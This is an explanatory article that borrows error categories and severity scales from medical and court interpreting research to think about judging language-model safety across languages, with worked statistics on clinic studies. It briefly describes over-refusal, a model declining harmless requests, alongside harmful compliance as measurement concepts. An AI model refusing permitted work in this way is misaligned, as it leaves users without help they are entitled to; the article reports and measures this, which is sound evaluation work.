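# Using interpreters' error categories to judge how safely language models work across languages

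## Interpreters, language models and people who cannot check the result

Interpreters translate what one person says into a language another person understands. Researchers who study their work record real conversations and compare the rendition (the interpreter's version) with the source (what the speaker said). Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer questions in dozens of languages after learning largely from English text. In both cases, someone has to act on words they cannot check.

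In the summer of 2005, a physician at a public hospital clinic in Northern California told a Spanish-speaking patient that the dose of extra-strength Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol), was two tablets every 6 hours. The interpreter told her she could take two tablets every 4 hours. This raised the daily total from eight tablets to twelve, or as much as 6 grams of the drug. The usual limit for an adult is 4 grams, and an overdose can destroy the liver. *Inaccurate Language Interpretation and Its Clinical Significance* (Nápoles, Santoyo-Olsson and colleagues, 2015) gives this as an example of a highly clinically significant error, a rating based on what the error could have led to, whether or not the patient was harmed.

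Neither the patient nor the physician could notice the error. The patient spoke only Spanish, and she heard an ordinary Spanish sentence with a plausible dose in it. The physician relied on the interpreter for everything said in Spanish. Bilingual researchers found the error later because they had both halves of the conversation.

Someone who reads only Yoruba and asks a language model a medical question in it is in a similar position. The answer may be wrong, or may leave out a warning that the same model would have given in English, and nothing on the screen shows this. The situations differ, though, because a model often answers a question directly, so there may be no original utterance to compare its answer with, and because the user can at least ask again.

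Researchers have measured both which interpreting errors are frequent and which do harm. An interpreter who drops half of a doctor's small talk makes more errors than one who changes a single number, but does much less damage. The case for using the same distinction and the same error categories to judge language models rests mostly on argument and needs testing.

### Interpreting and translation

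Translation is written and interpreting is spoken, according to the American Translators Association's *Consecutive vs. Simultaneous Interpreting*. The professions keep the two apart, although everyday English uses "translator" for both jobs. The difference matters for errors because a translator can reread a sentence and look up a word, while an interpreter usually hears the sentence only once and has to speak immediately.

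In consecutive interpreting, the interpreter translates after the speaker stops. This is the usual mode in medical appointments, where a turn may last a sentence or two, but a turn can also be a speech of around ten minutes. Nobody can remember a speech that long unaided, so interpreters take notes in symbols they devise themselves (a pitchfork might stand for agriculture). The *Glossary* of AIIC, the international association of conference interpreters, describes these notes as a record of the speech's logic and structure.

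In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, normally listening through headphones in a soundproof booth. The United Nations and the European Parliament work this way. The work is so demanding that partners generally swap about every 30 minutes. Interpreters have to manage their lag behind the speaker, which the American Translators Association calls the ear-voice span. If the lag is too long, they forget what came first. If it is too short, they start to copy the grammar of the original or mistranslate lookalike words, such as the Spanish *compromiso*, which usually means "commitment" rather than "compromise".

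*Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* (Kwan, Jeemi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 hospital studies. Two of them found fewer errors when interpreters worked simultaneously over a remote link, even though simultaneous interpreting looks harder than consecutive. This is possibly because simultaneous interpreters have less to hold in memory. But the comparison groups included untrained interpreters as well as professionals working consecutively, so training may explain part of the difference.

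Interpreters also differ in training. A professional interpreter is trained and has usually passed a test; those at the Californian clinic had completed a 40-hour course and an oral and written examination. Under draft standards from the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), an American body, professionals should keep the speaker's meaning "without adding, omitting, distorting or substituting ideas". NCIHC's *Prompts and Examples* explains that they should pass on everything, including remarks that seem irrelevant or rude. An ad hoc interpreter is an untrained person who steps in, such as a relative or a nurse. At the clinic, these were four patients' grown-up children and one nurse.

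The US Code of Federal Regulations requires the health providers it covers to offer a qualified interpreter where a patient needs one, and to have a qualified human translator review any machine translation of critical text. Practice is looser than these rules. *Use of Untrained Interpreters in the Inpatient Setting* (2026) reviewed the clinical notes of 1,379 hospital patients who preferred a language other than English and found an ad hoc interpreter recorded for 16.2% of them, most often a family member. The true share is probably higher, since staff are unlikely to record every time a relative interprets.

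When Nápoles and colleagues asked clinicians and patients to rate the interpreting after each visit, satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. Ad hoc interpreters made errors about twice as often as professionals, but clinicians' ratings did not differ significantly between types of interpreter. Patients rated professionals on video highest (4.3 out of 5), but gave in-person professionals and ad hoc interpreters the same average, 3.4. The groups were small, with only five visits each for in-person professionals and ad hoc interpreters. The researchers also suggest that clinicians' ratings may have been similar because busy doctors are content with any interpreter.

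### How a model trained mostly on English answers in other languages

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text. Tokens are words or fragments of words. At each step, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more likely.

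Much of that writing is English because much of the web is. W3Techs (2026) found English on 49.7% of the websites whose language it could identify, against 6.1% for Spanish and 6.0% for German. In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models for anyone to download, and its *Introducing gpt-oss* describes their training data as a "mostly English, text-only dataset". The data ran to trillions of tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card, so even if only 1% were in other languages, that would be more than ten billion tokens.

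Training a model on some languages can also improve its performance in others. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measured how well models trained on many languages, but no English, predicted English text. Their predictions improved as the training data included more text from languages with plenty of data, probably because several of these, such as German and French, are close to English. Predictions worsened as the share of languages with little data rose.

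A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models. Such a language can still have many speakers. Telugu, which often counts as lower-resource, has tens of millions. Researchers use different thresholds for what counts as low-resource. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing scale of six classes, from "Winners", with abundant text and strong institutional support, to "Left-Behinds", with virtually no usable data.

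What a model learns in one language carries over unevenly to others. Skills seem to transfer fairly well. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) studies reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. It reports that much of the improvement from training in one language also appears in others, though less appears in Swahili or Telugu.

Facts that a language model learns in one language transfer poorly to another. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) built models from scratch and added invented facts to the training text, for instance that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Because the facts were fictitious, the researchers knew exactly how often each had appeared in each language. They could then measure how much one exposure in Arabic helped a model answer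 a question in English, relative to one exposure in English, and the same in reverse. The figure was 0.9% in a small English–Arabic model and 5.9% in a model of 7 billion parameters.

Knowledge can fail to transfer between languages even when their grammar and script are the same. When Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in having separate sets of tokens, it learned both but transferred essentially nothing between them. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English-trained model on Persian text, after deleting every Persian sentence that mentioned the people, places and things in their test questions. Most of the facts the model had learned in English did not transfer to Persian.

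These are small models by present standards, and the best commercial ones score far more evenly across languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports Claude models' scores on Global-MMLU, a set of exam questions in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. In Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 98.5% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0%. The small gap for the larger model need not contradict the experiments with invented facts, since people write down exam knowledge in many languages and a large model may have been trained on it in several.

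An exam score is also weak evidence of how well a model writes. Slator's *Why OpenAI's Open-Weight GPT-OSS Is Getting the Language Industry's Attention* reports that the larger gpt-oss model did well on tests in 14 languages, but some early users complained of spelling and grammar mistakes in German and of "questionable" Japanese.

### Safety training and refusals

Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text, including text that explains how to hurt people. Developers address some of this problem by filtering the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and more of it in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes post-training as aiming to make the model's behaviour match the values in a written constitution. Safety training, the part of post-training that deals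 with harmful requests, teaches the model when to give a refusal, an answer that declines to help.

A model can make two kinds of error here. Harmful compliance is giving help that the model should have refused, such as explaining how to break into a neighbour's email. If the model instead declines a harmless or legitimate request, such as a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the error is over-refusal. A developer can eliminate either error by allowing enough of the other, because a model that refuses everything never complies with a harmful request. Either error rate is therefore almost meaningless without the other, and Anthropic tests harmful and benign requests separately.

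Some refusals come from outside the model. Many services run a classifier, a second program that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. The effect on users is much the same, and they may have no way to tell whether the model or the classifier caused the refusal.

Krasnodębska and colleagues found that developers train both safety behaviour and screening programs predominantly on English data that reflect Western norms. Developers hope that a model that has learned to refuse in English will also refuse in Burmese, but the reviewers call that assumption largely untested.

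### How a safety benchmark produces a number

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. For languages other than English, researchers often create the prompts by machine-translating an existing English set. The model under test answers every prompt, and a judge labels each answer, for example as safe or unsafe, or as a refusal or an attempt to help. If a model helps with 14 of 200 harmful requests in Swahili, its rate of harmful compliance is 7%. If it also refuses 10 of 200 harmless requests, its rate of over-refusal is 5%. Researchers repeat the test in each language and compare the rates.

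The judge, which may be a person or a program, does the job that the bilingual researchers did for the clinic recordings. Among the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, 26 relied on automated scoring alone, 12 combined it with human scoring and only 4 used human judges alone. In 23 of the studies, at least one judge was a language model. Researchers use models mostly to save money, since human judging of a benchmark in ten languages needs competent readers of all ten, and a model can label thousands of answers in an afternoon.

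A simple rate counts every failure equally. Refusing to write a birthday poem and refusing to explain the signs of an overdose each add one to the over-refusal total. The interpreter at the Californian clinic would likewise be scored as making one error for changing the 6 to a 4, and would have been scored the same for leaving out "good morning".

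## How interpreting researchers classify errors

Researchers have to classify interpreting errors before they can score a changed dose differently from a missing "good morning". The classification that researchers on simultaneous interpreting still cite most comes from *A Description of Various Types of Omissions, Additions and Errors of Translation* (Barik, 1971). It distinguishes between omitting something the speaker said, adding something the speaker did not say, and substituting something different. According to the abstract of the paper's 1994 reprint, Barik developed the scheme with professionals, students and amateurs, who interpreted taped passages between English and French. He called a substitution an error only if it was "at considerable variance" with the source.

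### Barik's subtypes

Barik divided omissions and additions into four subtypes each, and substitutions into five. Bozok and Kıncal (2022), in *Strategies and Errors in Simultaneous Interpreting*, define all thirteen. In an imaginary speech about a flood, with the renditions put back into English, they might look like this:

| Subtype | What the interpreter does | Source | Rendition |
|---|---|---|---|
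| Skipping omission | Drops a word or short phrase, with little loss | The old stone bridge collapsed. | The bridge collapsed. |
| Comprehension omission | Fails to follow a passage and loses its meaning | Insurers will pay if owners report the damage by Friday. | Insurers will pay. |
| Delay omission | Is still finishing one sentence and misses the next | (after a long list of villages) Two schools are closed. | (nothing) |
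| Compounding omission | Merges sentences, losing parts but keeping the gist | The mayor came on Monday. She met the families. | The mayor met the families. |
| Qualifier addition | Adds a describing word | There was a flood. | There was a terrible flood. |
| Elaboration addition | Adds an explanation or detail | The Red Cross helped. | The Red Cross, a relief organisation, helped. |
| Relationship addition | Adds a connecting word | The river rose. The families left. | The families left because the river rose. |
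| Closure addition | Adds words to round off an incomplete sentence | The army brought tents, blankets and pumps. | The army brought tents and things like that. |
| Mild semantic error | Mistranslates a word, with little effect on the sentence | The lorries arrived at dawn. | The vans arrived at dawn. |
| Gross semantic error | Mistranslates a word and changes what the sentence means | The water is safe to wash in. | The water is safe to drink. |
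| Mild phrasing change | Restructures the sentence and keeps the gist | We could not reach the village. | The village was out of our reach. |
| Substantial phrasing change | Says something quite different but keeps part of the gist | The shelter will stay open until every family has a home. | The shelter will help families for as long as it can. |
| Gross phrasing change | Loses the message, perhaps guessing from a few words | We asked for boats and none came. | We came by boat. |

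Not everything in the table is a mistake. Bozok and Kıncal point out that nobody should expect an interpreter to translate word for word, and that minor differences in wording are not substitutions. They also note that a gross phrasing change is an error in Barik's scheme, although its name does not include the word "error".

Which error subtypes are counted can reverse a result. Bozok and Kıncal had four professionals interpret one speech from Turkish into English and another from English into Turkish. They report 169 substitutions and errors into English, "increasing" to 195 into Turkish. But the five subtypes they list for the English renditions add up to 216. The total of 169 leaves out 47 gross phrasing changes, while the total of 195 includes 36 such changes. When both totals are counted the same way, the professionals made more substitutions and errors when interpreting into English.

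The omission subtypes have a different problem. They rest on several criteria at once, as Kıncal (2020) notes in *The Impact of Non-Native English on Omissions in Simultaneous Interpreting*. Skipping and compounding omissions are defined largely by how much of the message survives, but comprehension and delay omissions are defined by why the interpreter left something out. On a recording, a missing sentence sounds the same whether the interpreter misunderstood it or was still busy with the one before. Two of the ten students in the Turkish experiment never interpreted the opening sentence, perhaps because of a technical fault. Bozok and Kıncal could hear the speaker clearly on the students' recordings, so they counted the omissions as failures of comprehension or production, which is a reasonable guess about what happened in the students' minds.

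Sorting errors by cause can still be informative. Kıncal had eight students interpret a talk on climate change from English into Turkish. A North American read the first half and a West African with a strong accent read the second. Comprehension omissions rose from 10 to 71 in the second half, while delay omissions barely changed, from 24 to 22. A single total would have shown that the second half was harder, but not that the students had trouble understanding rather than keeping up. The evidence is limited. Every student heard the accented half last, when they were more tired, and a coder who expects an accent to cause misunderstanding may be more likely to classify omissions as comprehension failures.

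Kıncal also found seven omissions that fitted none of Barik's subtypes, because the context already made the missing information clear. Interpreters sometimes leave such information out on purpose. But *Omission in simultaneous interpreting as a deliberate act* (Korpal, 2012) reports that Barik accepted only omissions of articles, connectives and fillers such as "well" and "you see". Kıncal adds that Barik did not count a dropped false start or irrelevant repetition as an omission.

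Even the rule about fillers requires the interpreter to recognise a filler. *Perspectives linguistiques des erreurs d'interprétation judiciaire* (Pothier, 2025) recounts that the German word *ja* caused confusion at the Nuremberg trials because it can mean "yes" or merely fill a pause while the speaker thinks. An interpreter can correctly omit a *ja* that a defendant says while thinking, but translating it as "yes" may turn a hesitation into an admission.

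### Categories for conversations

Barik's interpreters listened to tapes, so they could not ask the speaker a question or be asked one. In a clinic, the interpreter sits between two people who can both respond, which allows errors that could not happen in Barik's experiment.

*Errors in Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences in Pediatric Encounters* (Flores, Laws and colleagues, 2003) is based on recordings of children's appointments at a hospital outpatient clinic over seven months, all with a Spanish interpreter. It sorts the errors into five categories. These include Barik's three (omission, addition and substitution), without the subtypes, and editorializing, in which the interpreter gives a personal view as if it were the speaker's.

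The new category was false fluency, in which the interpreter uses a wrong or nonexistent word as if it were correct. Someone who needs the Spanish for "embarrassed" might say *embarazada*, which means "pregnant", or might add a Spanish ending to an English word. The interpreter does not hesitate, so the listener has no warning of the error.

Nápoles and colleagues, who studied the Californian clinic, started from these five categories and added others based on their recordings. One addition was "answers for patient or clinician", in which the interpreter answers a question instead of passing it on. In their example, a clinician asks what the problem is, and the interpreter replies, without asking the patient, that she has a pain in the chest. The clinician then asks how often she has it. Again without asking her, the interpreter replies that she says she has had it for a week. Both answers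 may be true, perhaps because the patient said so earlier. But the second doesn't tell the clinician how often she has the pain, and the words "she says" make it sound like the patient's own answer.

Their example of editorializing comes from a visit about diabetes, which can damage the eyes. The patient says she has never seen an eye doctor. The interpreter passes this on, then remarks that it "doesn't make sense for diabetes". The clinician may well agree, but neither the patient nor the clinician said it.

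For court interpreting, Pothier sorts errors by linguistic level instead. Her collection of 37 errors from Canadian court documents and press articles has headings for syntax (how a sentence is built), semantics (what words mean) and pragmatics (what a speaker means by them in context). She also separates errors that had consequences from those that did not. She cites a case from Virginia in which a Spanish-speaking defendant panicked when an interpreter called his traffic violation a *violación*, which means "rape". This is a semantic error, but Flores and colleagues' clinical scheme would classify it as false fluency. The clinical label better describes what the listener experienced but is less useful for identifying what the interpreter needs to learn. Pothier's collection is also biased towards errors that people noticed, since others would not reach court documents or the press.

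### Changes that are not errors

An interpreter who never added, dropped or replaced a word would be hard to understand. Flores and colleagues therefore exclude four kinds of change, which are easiest to see with made-up cases:

- **Idiom.** A doctor says that a child is "out of the woods", and the interpreter says that the child is out of danger.
- **Jargon.** "Hypertension" becomes "high blood pressure".
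- **Contextual clarification.** "Give it to her twice a day" becomes "give her the antibiotic twice a day".
- **Cultural explanation.** A mother says that her son has *empacho*, and the interpreter explains that this is a traditional name for a kind of blocked digestion.

In a word-by-word comparison, all of these are substitutions or additions. Under Barik's scheme, the explanation of *empacho* would be an elaboration addition. The same sentence can therefore raise an interpreter's error count in one study but not in another, so comparing counts between studies is risky without checking what each study excludes.

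The exclusions also require the coder to know what the speaker meant. The rendition "Give her the antibiotic" is a helpful clarification if the doctor meant the antibiotic, but an error, possibly a dangerous one, if the doctor meant the painkiller. A coder who has only the one sentence cannot tell which it is.

Nápoles and colleagues put requests for clarification in a separate category and count them as accurate interpreting. In their example, an interpreter telling a patient to take two teaspoons of cough medicine twice a day stops to check in English whether it is two times or four. The researchers treat this question as part of the interpreter's job because it can prevent a wrong dose, although a strict coder could call it an addition because nobody else said it. Penalising such questions would encourage interpreters to guess.

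### Errors that fit more than one category

Some of the examples that Nápoles and colleagues give for one error category could fit another just as well. One patient said that his ears were fine but he could not hear well, and that his ears felt more blocked on some days than on others. The interpreter told the clinician that the patient's ears were OK, that "he is deaf" and that he could not hear well.

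The researchers coded this as an addition, which is defensible because the interpreter conveyed "he can't hear well" and then added "he is deaf". But "deaf" could also be a substitution, since it is a stronger word than the patient's own description. The interpreter also omitted the good days and bad days. These may matter most to a doctor, because blockage that comes and goes suggests a different problem from permanent deafness.

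In another example, a clinician asked whether a patient felt better than before the surgery, and the interpreter asked whether she felt better now. Nápoles and colleagues classified this as a substitution, but it would also fit well as an omission, since the interpreter left out the surgery.

False fluency overlaps with substitution even more. The 2015 study defines false fluency as interpreting "with an incorrect word or phrase", and nearly every substitution also involves an incorrect word or phrase. In the study's example, the interpreter stumbled over a blood pressure of 100 over 60, then gave it as 100 over 610 and called it normal. A coder who thinks the interpreter could not manage Spanish numbers will choose false fluency, while one who looks only at the two numbers will choose substitution.

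These overlaps matter little when a study reports only total errors, but they matter more when it compares categories, because the definitions are not equally strict. In Nápoles and colleagues' scheme, a substitution has to change the meaning, while an omission only has to leave out a word or phrase, whether or not the meaning changes. For example, leaving out "hello" is an omission, but replacing it with "good morning" is not an error.

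The difference in strictness inflates the number of omissions, which were the most common error in the study. It also makes the average omission look milder, because the count includes harmless omissions but not harmless substitutions. This could partly explain why the researchers rated substitutions as clinically significant more often than omissions. It cannot be the full explanation, because they also rated additions as significant more often than omissions, and an addition does not have to change the meaning either.

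### How well coders agree

Korpal writes that researchers classify errors differently and that their classifications seem to rest on "subjective observation rather than objective dogma". One way to test this is to give two people the same transcript and see whether they mark the same errors.

Flores and colleagues checked how well coders agreed on two of their 13 transcripts. At first, the coders agreed on 60% of the errors. They also judged whether each error was of potential consequence, meaning that it could alter a decision or outcome, whether or not harm followed. Their agreement on this, measured by a statistic called kappa, was 0.57 and rose to 0.99 after the researchers refined the categories.

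Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders judge 100 errors, and each calls 60 consequential and 40 harmless. If they assigned these labels at random in the same proportions, they would both choose "consequential" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and "harmless" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree by chance 52% of the time. If they actually agree on 80 of the 100, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The first result, 0.57, was a little over halfway between the two.

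The correction matters most when one label is rare, as serious errors are. Suppose instead that each coder calls only 7 of the 100 errors consequential, and that they agree on 94. Kappa is only 0.54 despite this high raw agreement, because chance alone would produce about 87% agreement. Both coders chose "consequential" for just four of the ten errors that at least one of them gave that label.

The 60% figure has no such correction, and one would be hard to calculate because two people looking for errors in a transcript have no fixed list of cases to judge. Both leave almost every word unmarked, and if those words counted as agreement, any two coders would agree nearly perfectly.

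The kappa of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, measured the coders' agreement on whether errors were consequential, not on whether they found the same errors. It came from only two transcripts, after the researchers had reworked the categories. This is good evidence that people can agree on how to apply the rules, but weaker evidence that someone with only the written definitions would make the same judgments. One author coded the other eleven transcripts, so most of the study's errors depend on one person's judgment.

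In the study by Nápoles and colleagues, two behavioural scientists independently coded every transcript without knowing what type of interpreter had been present. The team then discussed the differences, replaying the recordings where necessary, until all four of its coders agreed. This probably catches more mistakes than a single coder would, but the final codes do not show how much the coders disagreed at first.

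### What counts as one error

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make one, and researchers disagree about what counts as an opportunity. Nápoles and colleagues divided their transcripts into text units. A new unit began when a speaker paused after a statement or when someone else started talking, so a unit could be a single phrase or several paragraphs. Coders gave each unit one code. If a unit contained more than one error, they coded only the one that departed furthest from the speaker's meaning. The researchers describe units with multiple errors as infrequent, though the example of the patient with blocked ears seems to be one.

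Suppose that a doctor speaks four sentences of ten words each without a pause, and the interpreter changes one number and leaves out one whole sentence. The error rate per word is 28%, because 11 of the 40 words are wrong or missing. The rate per sentence is 50%, because two of the four sentences contain an error. The rate per text unit is 100%, because the unbroken speech is a single unit, and the two errors are recorded as one. If the doctor had paused after every sentence, there would have been four text units and the rate would have been 50%. The rate per text unit therefore depends on how often the doctor pauses as well as on how accurately the interpreter works.

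Other researchers use other units. Kıncal divided the climate talk into 95 propositions, groups of words that make sense on their own, most of them a single sentence. Korpal scored only 19 places in each of two short speeches, which he chose because interpreters seemed likely to leave them out. His method suits a study of what interpreters omit, but the resulting percentage can't be used to estimate how much of an ordinary speech they omit. Additions are also hard to include in any rate based on the source speech, because an added sentence doesn't correspond to anything in the source.

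The choice of unit can also change how large the difference between interpreters appears. In the Californian study, 54% of text units were inaccurate with ad hoc interpreters, against 23% with professionals on video, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. But visits with ad hoc interpreters also had more text units, about 118 each against 83. That works out to about 64 errors per visit with an ad hoc interpreter and 19 with a professional on video, a ratio of more than 3 to 1. The rate per unit is a better measure of an interpreter's skill, while the number per visit is closer to how many errors a patient is exposed to.

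## Which interpreting errors do harm

A patient's risk depends on which errors an interpreter makes as well as how many. Glenn Flores, an American paediatrician, led two studies of children's medical visits with Spanish-speaking families. The share of errors with potential consequences was 63% in the first study but 18% in the second.

### From 63% to 18%

Flores, Laws and colleagues (2003) found 396 interpreting errors in 13 visits to a hospital outpatient clinic. Omissions made up 52% of them, and some could be dangerous, as when an interpreter skipped a question about drug allergies. Invented instructions could also be dangerous. One interpreter told a mother to put amoxicillin, an oral antibiotic, in her child's ears.

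Nine years later, *Errors of Medical Interpretation and Their Potential Clinical Consequences* (Flores, Abreu and colleagues, 2012) analysed 57 visits to the two largest children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. Professionals interpreted at 20 visits and ad hoc interpreters at 27. The other ten had no interpreter, so the errors there presumably came from doctors and families trying to speak each other's language. Flores's summary in Physician's Weekly gives an example of a consequential error, saying tablespoons of medicine instead of teaspoons, which would triple the dose.

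| | 2003 study | 2012 study |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 13 | 57 |
| Errors | 396 | 1,884 |
| Errors per visit | 30 | 33 |
| Share of potential consequence | 63% | 18% |
| Share with professional or hospital interpreters | 53% | 12% |
| Share with ad hoc interpreters | 77% | 22% |
| Share with no interpreter | not studied | 20% |
| Errors of potential consequence per visit | 19 | 6 |

The number of errors per visit was almost the same in both studies, so the fall has to come from the errors themselves or from how the researchers judged them. Labaf, Shahvaraninasab and colleagues (2019) suggest one explanation in *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, their study of patients' relatives interpreting in emergency departments in Tehran. The ad hoc interpreters in the two studies may have been different kinds of people.

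This cannot be the main reason, because the share for professionals fell just as steeply, from 53% to 12%. A different mix of professionals and ad hoc interpreters cannot explain the fall either, because the worst group in the second study did far better than the best group in the first. The change of setting also does not explain it, since errors in an emergency department should, if anything, matter more.

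The shares for both kinds of interpreter fell to about a quarter of their earlier values. This is roughly what would happen if the researchers had become stricter about what counts as a potential consequence, but the cause is unclear. The first study was also small enough that a few unusual visits could have affected its result.

The comparison between groups is more dependable than either percentage. In both studies, ad hoc interpreters' errors were more often potentially consequential than professionals'. Kwan and colleagues count five American studies in which professional interpreters made fewer such errors than ad hoc interpreters or people communicating without an interpreter.

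In one of the studies that Kwan and colleagues reviewed, healthcare staff made mistakes when speaking Spanish themselves, an error called false fluency, even during visits that had a hospital interpreter. In 58% of these cases, the interpreter was out of the room or interpreting by telephone. In the other 42%, the interpreter did not correct the mistake.

Training made a large difference among the professionals in the 2012 study. Those with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, and 2% of their errors were of potential consequence. Those with less training made a median of 33 errors per visit, and 12% were of potential consequence. Multiplying these figures gives roughly one potentially consequential error in every four visits for the better-trained group and four in every visit for the other, though this is only approximate because a median is not an average.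 Years of experience made no significant difference.

Flores and colleagues conclude that requiring 100 hours of training might greatly reduce errors and their consequences. The evidence is promising but limited, because it comes from only 20 visits and interpreters who complete a long course may differ in other ways from those who do not. The researchers also compared only two groups, so they cannot show that 100 hours is the right threshold.

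### Grading how serious an error is

A yes-or-no label treats a tripled dose and a slightly muddled medical history as equally bad if both could affect care. In *The Impact of Medical Interpretation Method on Time and Errors* (2007), Francesca Gany and colleagues used a scale with five steps instead:

1. clinically insignificant
2. mildly clinically significant
3. moderately clinically significant
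4. highly clinically significant
5. potentially life-threatening

Gany's team compared remote simultaneous interpreting with other methods on the same scripted consultations, so every interpreter had equally difficult material. The Commonwealth Fund's *A Matter of Interpretation?* reports that errors of at least moderate significance were 12 times as common with the other methods, though some of the interpreters using them were untrained.

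Nápoles and colleagues used the same scale for the recordings from the Californian clinic, but dropped the fifth step because they found no error that severe. Two doctors rated every error, and they judged the changed Tylenol dose highly significant. In one moderately significant error, a patient who was short of breath said that his chest did not hurt, but the interpreter told the clinician that he had "pain, chest pain". A doctor might well check a breathless patient's heart either way, which could be why the raters did not choose a higher grade.

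Most errors were much less serious than these. The average rating was 1.67, between insignificant and mild. Only 7.1% of the 871 errors were moderately or highly significant, and these are the "serious" errors in what follows. The study reports how many errors of each type the interpreters made and what percentage were serious. Multiplying the two gives the number of serious errors of each type:

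| Type of error | Errors | Percentage serious | Serious errors | Share of all serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 565 | 6.0% | 34 | 55% |
| Answering for a party | 115 | 8.7% | 10 | 16% |
| Substitution | 108 | 13.0% | 14 | 23% |
| False fluency | 39 | 5.1% | 2 | 3% |
| Editorializing | 28 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Addition | 16 | 12.5% | 2 | 3% |
| Total | 871 | 7.1% | 62 | 100% |

Of the three most common types of error, omissions were the least likely to be serious, about half as likely as substitutions. But they made up 65% of all errors, so they still accounted for more than half of the serious ones.

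Someone who hears one substitution and one omission, and has time to check only one of them, should usually check the substitution. But a clinic manager who wants fewer serious errors overall should look first at omissions. If the clinic halved its omissions, and the serious ones fell in proportion, it would avoid 17 serious errors, compared with 14 if it eliminated every substitution.

The average ratings barely reflect this. On a four-point scale, substitutions averaged 1.80 and omissions 1.66. There are so many harmless errors that the few dangerous ones have little effect on the averages.

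### The same pattern in Tehran

Labaf and colleagues found a similar pattern, but with a different type of error ranked first. They recorded 20 interviews in which a relative interpreted for a patient who spoke Azeri but not Persian. Two Azeri-speaking doctors then listened for errors and judged which could significantly affect diagnosis or treatment.

The first doctor counted 61 errors, of which 41 were additions, 14 were omissions and 6 were mistranslations, a category close to substitution. Two-thirds of the mistranslations were significant, compared with about a third of the additions, but additions were so common that they still made up 13 of the 22 significant errors. The second doctor counted 11 mistranslations and judged fewer than half of them significant, but found the same number of significant additions as the first.

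Labaf and colleagues' table shows that the doctors judged 36% and 35% of the errors significant, and that only four of the significant errors on each doctor's list were mistranslations. This contradicts their statements that about half of all the errors were important and that most of the important ones were mistranslations. The doctors did not write down the words they objected to, so nobody can check individual judgments.

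The doctors found only about three errors per interview, compared with 27 per visit in California. The interviews were short, at about 15 minutes, and the researchers had asked the relatives to translate everything. But the doctors were also identifying errors by ear, and probably missed many small omissions that the Californian coders could see in a transcript. This would make omissions look rarer and, on average, more serious than they were. The doctors judged at least 36% of the omissions they found significant, six times the Californian figure.

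### How far to trust the ranking

The Californian percentages for the rarer types rest on very few errors. Only 16 were additions, and two of those were serious. Suppose that an addition were really no more dangerous than an omission, with a 6% chance of being serious. The probability of finding at least two serious ones among 16 would then be:

1 − 0.94¹⁶ − (16 × 0.06 × 0.94¹⁵) ≈ 0.25

A result like the study's would therefore occur by luck about a quarter of the time. The 0% for editorializing could also be luck. If each of those 28 errors had the average 7.1% chance of being serious, there would be about a 13% probability that none of them was.

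The gap between substitutions and omissions is harder to attribute to chance. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in only one or two out of 100 samples of this size. But many of the errors come from the same interpreter in the same visit, so they are not fully independent and the real uncertainty is greater.

The looser definition of an omission may explain more of the gap between omissions and substitutions than chance does. Suppose that 300 of the 565 omissions changed nothing, like a dropped "hello". If the coders had ignored those, 34 of the remaining 265 omissions would have been serious, or 12.8%, which is almost the same as for substitutions. Nobody has counted how many omissions changed nothing, but 300 is not an absurd guess.

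The higher rate for substitutions may therefore come partly or wholly from the coding rules. The only other evidence that omissions are milder than errors that add or change something is the rate for additions, which is based on two errors. The number of serious omissions is more reliable than the rate, because excluding harmless omissions would change the percentage that were serious but the count would still be 34.

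### Trained and untrained interpreters

Ad hoc interpreters at the Californian clinic made more errors than professionals, but it is less clear whether each error was more likely to be serious. Serious errors made up 8% of the errors by ad hoc interpreters, 7% of those by professionals on video and 3% of those by professionals in person. If the true shares were equal, differences at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven (p = 0.14), which researchers do not normally treat as significant.

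Nápoles and colleagues report a significant difference between in-person professionals and ad hoc interpreters after adjusting for the patient's age and sex and the visit's length and complexity. They give it as an odds ratio of −0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.05 to 0.92. But an odds ratio cannot be negative, because it is one set of odds divided by another, and odds are the number of times an event happens divided by the number of times it does not.

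The numbers the paper prints as odds ratios are almost certainly logarithms of odds ratios. In its counts for errors of all kinds, ad hoc interpreters got 321 text units wrong and 269 right, so their odds of an error were 1.19. In-person professionals got 129 wrong and 389 right, so their odds were 0.33. Dividing 0.33 by 1.19 gives an odds ratio of 0.28, whose natural logarithm is about −1.28. The paper's adjusted "odds ratio" for the same comparison is −1.25.

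Converting them back gives sensible results:

| In-person professionals compared with ad hoc interpreters | Printed figure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | −1.25 | 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.39 |
| An error being serious | −0.06 | 0.94 | 0.35 to 2.5 |

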